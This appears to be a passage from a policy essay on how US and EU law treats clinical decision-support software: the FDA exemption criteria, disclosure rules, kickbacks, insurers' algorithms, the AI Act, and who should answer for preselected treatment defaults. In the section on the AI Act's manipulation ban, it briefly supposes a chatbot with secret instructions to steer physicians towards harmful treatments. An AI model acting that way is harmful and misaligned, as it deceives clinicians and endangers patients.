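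The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps choose a treatment can count as one. If it does, the developer may need FDA clearance or approval. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets all four criteria explained in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The last column shows how these criteria apply to the invented woman with diabetes.

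| Criterion | What it requires | Her software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments | A single blood sugar result from the laboratory is fine, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is not |
| 2. Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline | Meets the criterion |
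| 3. Recommendations | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | A list with the tablet and the injection meets the criterion, but "Add the tablet" alone does not |
| 4. Basis | It lets the professional review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she needn't rely mainly on them | Meets the criterion if her physician can see the guideline and the data used, and has time to read them |

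The requirement to offer a list of treatments comes from the FDA's 2022 guidance, which Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces. Congress didn't mention lists. The agency reasoned that software meets the third criterion only if it informs a physician's judgement rather than directing it. Citing automation bias, it argued that a physician who sees a single output is more likely to accept it without considering other information. A list of treatments, even a ranked one, therefore met the criterion, and a single treatment didn't.

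Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the FDA seemed to give weight to the plural "recommendations" in the statute. This is a weak basis, because plural words in federal statutes generally include the singular unless the context indicates otherwise.

The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. Under the revised guidance, a single specific output still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that this lets the FDA start enforcing those rules later if it sees a need.

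The exception doesn't cover "Add the tablet", since the injection is also a defensible choice for the woman with diabetes. The developer can avoid the problem by listing both drugs with the tablet first. A list with one box already ticked presumably meets the third criterion too, since the FDA's explanation of it doesn't mention preselection. However, the tick may influence her physician more than a single suggestion he has to order himself.

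### Whether the FDA was right to relax the rule

Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) recounts critics' complaint that the 2022 rule made developers build "artificial choice" into their tools even where guidelines clearly favoured one treatment. The complaint is sound, because "Stop metformin" needs no alternative beside it when a patient's kidneys function too poorly for the drug. A filler option can also do harm, given the evidence that adding even an inferior drug can change which of the other drugs physicians choose.

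The guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate" in the new exception, so a developer can now escape regulation by deciding that the alternatives aren't appropriate. Developers could escape regulation under the 2022 rule by padding the list, but the new exception is more tempting for anyone who wants to leave out an expensive drug or a competitor's product.

The FDA's own examples are permissive. They include software that recommends one specific antibiotic, software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to either conservative treatment or a surgeon, and software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment based partly on the patient's preferences. In the last example, more than one plan is presumably appropriate, since the patient's preferences can change it.

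In the agency's webinar for developers, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that the exception covers an estimate of a patient's future risk of heart disease but not of the risk in the next 24 hours. The 24-hour estimate fails the fourth criterion because the physician has too little time to review its basis. A sepsis alarm remains a regulated device for the same reason.

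Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA was often too strict with low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of safety, especially for risk scores that lack proper validation. They also find it unusual that the agency made such changes without first seeking public comment. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) describes the change as pragmatic at first glance but calls for closer scrutiny of its trade-offs.

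Both sides may attach too much importance to the number of options. The trials that compared one option with several measured which treatment physicians chose, not whether they caught wrong advice, so they provide no evidence that a list protects against automation bias. Offering several options also doesn't protect against a bad list, such as Practice Fusion's ten-entry menu.

Relaxing the rule seems right for clear-cut cases, with the fourth criterion as the better safeguard for the rest. In the FDA's examples, the software shows the physician the basis for a ranking and reports any expected data missing from the record. By that standard, software arguably isn't exempt if its ranking includes an undisclosed cost term or if it treats a new patient's missing entry as "no heart disease" without telling the physician. The FDA only recommends these disclosures, though, and developers may meet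 the criterion in other ways. A hospital should ask its vendor which criteria the product meets and, if the product shows only one treatment, who decided that no other was appropriate.

Software that gives recommendations directly to patients counts as a device, although, under other policies, the FDA chooses not to regulate some of it. The status of chatbots for clinicians is less settled, and Covington notes that the guidance doesn't explain how they could meet the criteria. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper classifies these devices by how independently they act and how much a wrong output would matter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach in principle. For therapy proposals, any assessment of how independently the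 software acts should consider whether an order goes ahead unless somebody cancels it.

### What American vendors and hospitals must disclose

Federal law will soon require less disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health records. Since January 2025, a certified record that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including who built it, who paid for it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. ONC will drop this requirement on December 28, 2026, along with the developer's duty to manage the tool's risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

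HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some facts that an auditor of defaults needs, including the funding source and whether the tool uses demographic data or information about a patient's social circumstances. A hospital would have learned more from a drug company's name in the funding field of a pain alert than it did from the menu.

The office argued that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions and that compliance discouraged investment. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change. Most public comments on the descriptions opposed removing them, and some commenters pointed out that the real readers are the people who buy software and check its safety. This objection seems stronger than the office's argument, since a purchasing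 committee may need to read the funding field only once to prevent years of biased proposals.

The $1.55 billion saving that Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* is for the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria, so it does not settle what developers should disclose. ONC promises in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that developers will have more time for what hospitals and practices need. Hospitals and practices need to know who paid for an alert, and from late December they will have to demand that information in the purchase contract, ideally again with every update.

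A federal rule against discrimination is still in force. Since May 2025, it has required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use traits such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. The rule covers simple fixed rules as well as AI. It applies well to the old kidney equation but poorly to the hypothetical newcomers, because the software that disadvantaged them used only gaps in their records, not any of these traits.

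State law can also require disclosure to patients. Since September 2025, Texas has required physicians who use AI for a diagnosis or a recommended course of treatment to tell their patients. The statute doesn't require physicians to say which options the software left out.

### Payments for a place in the software

The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony to knowingly and willfully offer, pay, request or accept anything of value in return for ordering or recommending care that a federal health programme pays for. Because the statute covers recommending, a software company can violate it without writing a prescription. Several courts have held that inducing such orders need only be one purpose of the payment. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

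The law doesn't prohibit every default with a financial motive. A hospital that preselects a cheaper tablet to protect its own budget, for example, hasn't taken a bribe. The statute also protects discounts that buyer and seller report properly. A manufacturer therefore commits a crime if it pays a vendor to favour its injection, but it can generally offer the hospital a lower price, and the hospital may then decide to preselect the injection. The distinction has some justification, because the discount also lowers the cost of care. But the physician sees the same preselected option in both cases, so the hospital should disclose discounts and rebates beside the default, as it would a payment.

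### Rules for insurers' algorithms

State laws focus on refusals. Since January 2025, California has allowed insurers to use AI when they review requests for care, but only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may decide that care isn't medically necessary. The software must consider the patient's history and can't rely solely on group data. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such refusal personally.

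These laws generally don't apply to employers that insure their own staff, or to Medicare Advantage plans like those in the nH Predict dispute. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base coverage decisions on each patient's circumstances. But UnitedHealth says physicians already make all its decisions to refuse coverage, so requiring a physician's decision wouldn't by itself change how nH Predict influences when reviews happen.

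Human review can greatly increase the share of requests approved. Medicare is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states and pays the vendors partly from the savings on refused care. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, so they approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI hadn't. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong about those 22, since passing doubtful cases to a person is sensible. The figures are public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The records also showed that Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors within three months.

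All these protections begin when somebody requests care. If an insurer's limit is built into a physician's software, the physician may never think of the injection and so never request it. Without a request, no reviewer looks at the case and the patient has no refusal to appeal. A payer that supplies or pays for a default in a physician's software should therefore have to disclose it as it would a coverage rule.

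### What applies in the European Union

European device law has no exemption for software that lists several options. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The FDA treats alerts of this kind as exempt. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is usually in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. Manufacturers must also reduce the risk of mistakes in use, and that duty should cover cases where a physician signs a dangerous preselected dose out of habit. The European Commission proposed revising the regulation in December 2025, so buyers should check the current classes.

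The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand, disregard and override the output, and can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and gives particular attention to systems that make recommendations for people to act on. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A physician who needs her manager's permission to override a proposal would be unlikely to have that authority.

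These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulative techniques | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that decides who qualifies for public health care | December 2, 2027 (previously August 2, 2026) |
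| Duties for AI in medical devices | August 2, 2028 (previously August 2, 2027) |

The delay may last longer for existing products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* mentions a grace period that generally exempts systems on the market before the relevant date from the duties until their design changes significantly. A hospital that buys software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the legal guarantee of effective oversight, unless it writes one into the contract.

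The ban on manipulation already applies, but few defaults will violate it. It covers only AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A visible tick beside a reasonable drug clearly doesn't meet these conditions, but a chatbot with secret instructions to steer physicians towards harmful treatments probably does. It doesn't matter that the physician is deceived but the patient is harmed, because the ban also covers harm to people other than the one deceived.

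The Act also applies only to AI, and its definition generally excludes systems that just carry out rules written by people. The ban would not cover an order set with a pre-ticked option or a pain alert triggered by two scores, however manipulative their purpose.

### Dividing the duties

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are asking the FDA to make developers answer for the safety and performance of these devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. A sensible principle is that whoever can change a setting should answer for it. Developers should therefore answer for the model itself, while hospitals should answer for any pre-ticked box or sentence about costs that they add, which the developer may not know about.

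| Party | Decides | Has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | What the software can propose, and its settings on delivery | Funders, basis of the ranking, test results and every change |
| Hospital | Which defaults and wording its physicians see | Owner, reason, discounts and results by patient group |
| Physician | What to recommend to this patient | That software made a proposal, what it left out, and whether cost played a part |
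| Payer | What it will pay for | The limit, the reason for it and how to appeal |

The physician's duty has to be limited because she doesn't have time between appointments to check the funding of every alert. She can pass on only what the other three have told her.

For every default and every rule that hides an option, the hospital should keep a short public record. For the invented diabetes software, it could look like this:

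| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Propose the injection only for patients with heart disease on record |
| Owner | Head of the pharmacy committee, by name |
| Reason | The insurer doesn't pay for the injection otherwise |
| Would the rule stay if both drugs cost the same? | No |
| Funding | No payments from manufacturers; the insurer shares savings with the hospital |
| Expected effect | 400 of 1,000 patients receive no proposal for the injection |
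| Review | In 12 months, or sooner if the price, guideline or software changes |
| Appeal | The physician requests an exception and the insurer answers within three working days; the patient can then ask for an outside review |

The owner should be one person, because a committee can go years without noticing that nobody has reviewed a rule. That person needs the power to switch the rule off and shouldn't receive a bonus that depends on the savings. The funding entry in this example is a concern because the hospital itself gains when patients go without the injection, so someone without a stake in the savings should approve the rule.

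A review date only works if missing it has consequences. The software could remove the preselection on that day, so that physicians have to choose until somebody renews it. A few defaults, such as a safe maximum dose, should stay in place because removing them would be dangerous, and the owner's superior should get a reminder instead. A rule that hides an option should also lapse, so that the option reappears.

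Appeals need two routes. The first should give a patient who wants the injection an answer about her own case within days. The second should let a physician who thinks the rule is wrong challenge it for everyone, and should require the rule's owner to reply in writing. Without the second route, a hospital could grant exceptions for years and never correct the rule.

A practice with three physicians can't do all this. It has no pharmacy committee and may never open the configuration file. Its vendor should therefore complete a record for each default before delivering the software, and turn off any preselection that lacks one.
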